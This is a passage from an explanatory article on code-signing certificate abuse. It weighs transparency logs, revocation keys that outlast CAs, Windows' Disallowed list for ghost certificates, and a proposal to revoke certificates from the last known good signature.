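CAs already record website certificates in public logs. Zhao and colleagues want similar logs for code signing, which would record identities and signed files as Sigstore does. A publisher could then search for certificates issued in its name. If Windows also rejected certificates without proof of logging, a forger with a key like eMudhra's would have to log a forged certificate publicly before Windows would accept it.

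Logging certificates alone would expose only some of the abuse. Zhao and colleagues could identify the kind of abuse for 602 certificates. Criminals had obtained 193 of these (32%) with the stolen identity of a real company or person, who might have noticed the certificate in a log. Another 125 were in invented names that nobody would be watching for. The remaining 284 were abused with stolen keys and would have looked normal in a log because the CA had issued them to the right publisher.

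The log would expose a stolen key only if it also recorded every signature. The publisher could then find signatures it had not made, as Sigstore's users can, which would shorten D, the largest term for the desktop computer. But competitors could also see when a company signs a new program. Even a log of certificates alone would permanently publish the names of developers who sign under their own names.

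Windows would also need an exception for software signed before the rule began. The exception should depend on a trusted timestamp, not on the age of the certificate. Otherwise a thief with an old key could sign new malware that Windows would accept, as happened with the exception for old driver certificates.

A complete log would make a system like CRLite possible for code signing, although the system might not need such strong compression. A list of 100,000 revoked certificates, with a 32-byte hash for each, would be only 3.2 MB. Unlike CRLite, the list could never drop expired certificates, because signatures on timestamped malware stay valid after the certificates expire.

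### Can revocation outlast the CA?

Ghost certificates exist because the key that could revoke them is gone. Zhao and colleagues propose signing revocations with a separate key, which a CA could replace whenever necessary.

This would create another key worth stealing, since a thief could use it to disable honest publishers' software or hide real revocations. A CA would also have to pay for the service for decades after its customers had stopped paying. Computers that no longer get Windows updates would not accept the new key.

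Microsoft could deal with known ghost certificates sooner by adding them to the Disallowed list, which can name a single publisher's certificate whether or not its CA still exists. Zhao and colleagues overlook this list when they argue that ghost certificates are effectively impossible to revoke because Windows relies only on the revocation addresses in a certificate. Listing all 3,789 certificates that met the researchers' conditions for ghosts, again at 32 bytes each, would take about 121 kB.

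The drawback is that the Disallowed list appears to work like a hard revocation, with no cutoff date to protect files signed earlier. At least one ghost certificate had signed more than 60 harmless files before criminals used it, and those files would stop working too. Microsoft, which intended the list for major incidents, would have to decide thousands of such cases and would gain much more power as a result. It could start with certificates that have signed only malware.

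### Naming the last good signature

In a January 2026 message to a security mailing list, Jacob Bachmeyer proposed that each revocation give the time of the last signature known to predate the key's theft. Files with later timestamps would fail verification, and the publisher would have to re-sign any genuine ones with a new key. Older files would still pass, but the user should see a notice that the key was later compromised.

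CAs can already backdate a revocation, but if they choose the date of the earliest malware they have found, signatures on any older malware stay valid. Bachmeyer's rule prevents this when the company knows which genuine signature was its last before the theft. If the company made that signature on an installer on 1 February, everything signed with the stolen key after that date becomes invalid, including malware that nobody has found.

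The publisher has to re-sign everything it released after 1 February and get the new copies to its users. OpenAI's difficulty in 2026 shows how long that can take. Some publishers won't know when the theft happened, so for them the date would still be a guess. The rule also relies on the publisher's honesty, so CAs should keep using hard revocation for certificates that criminals obtained under false names.
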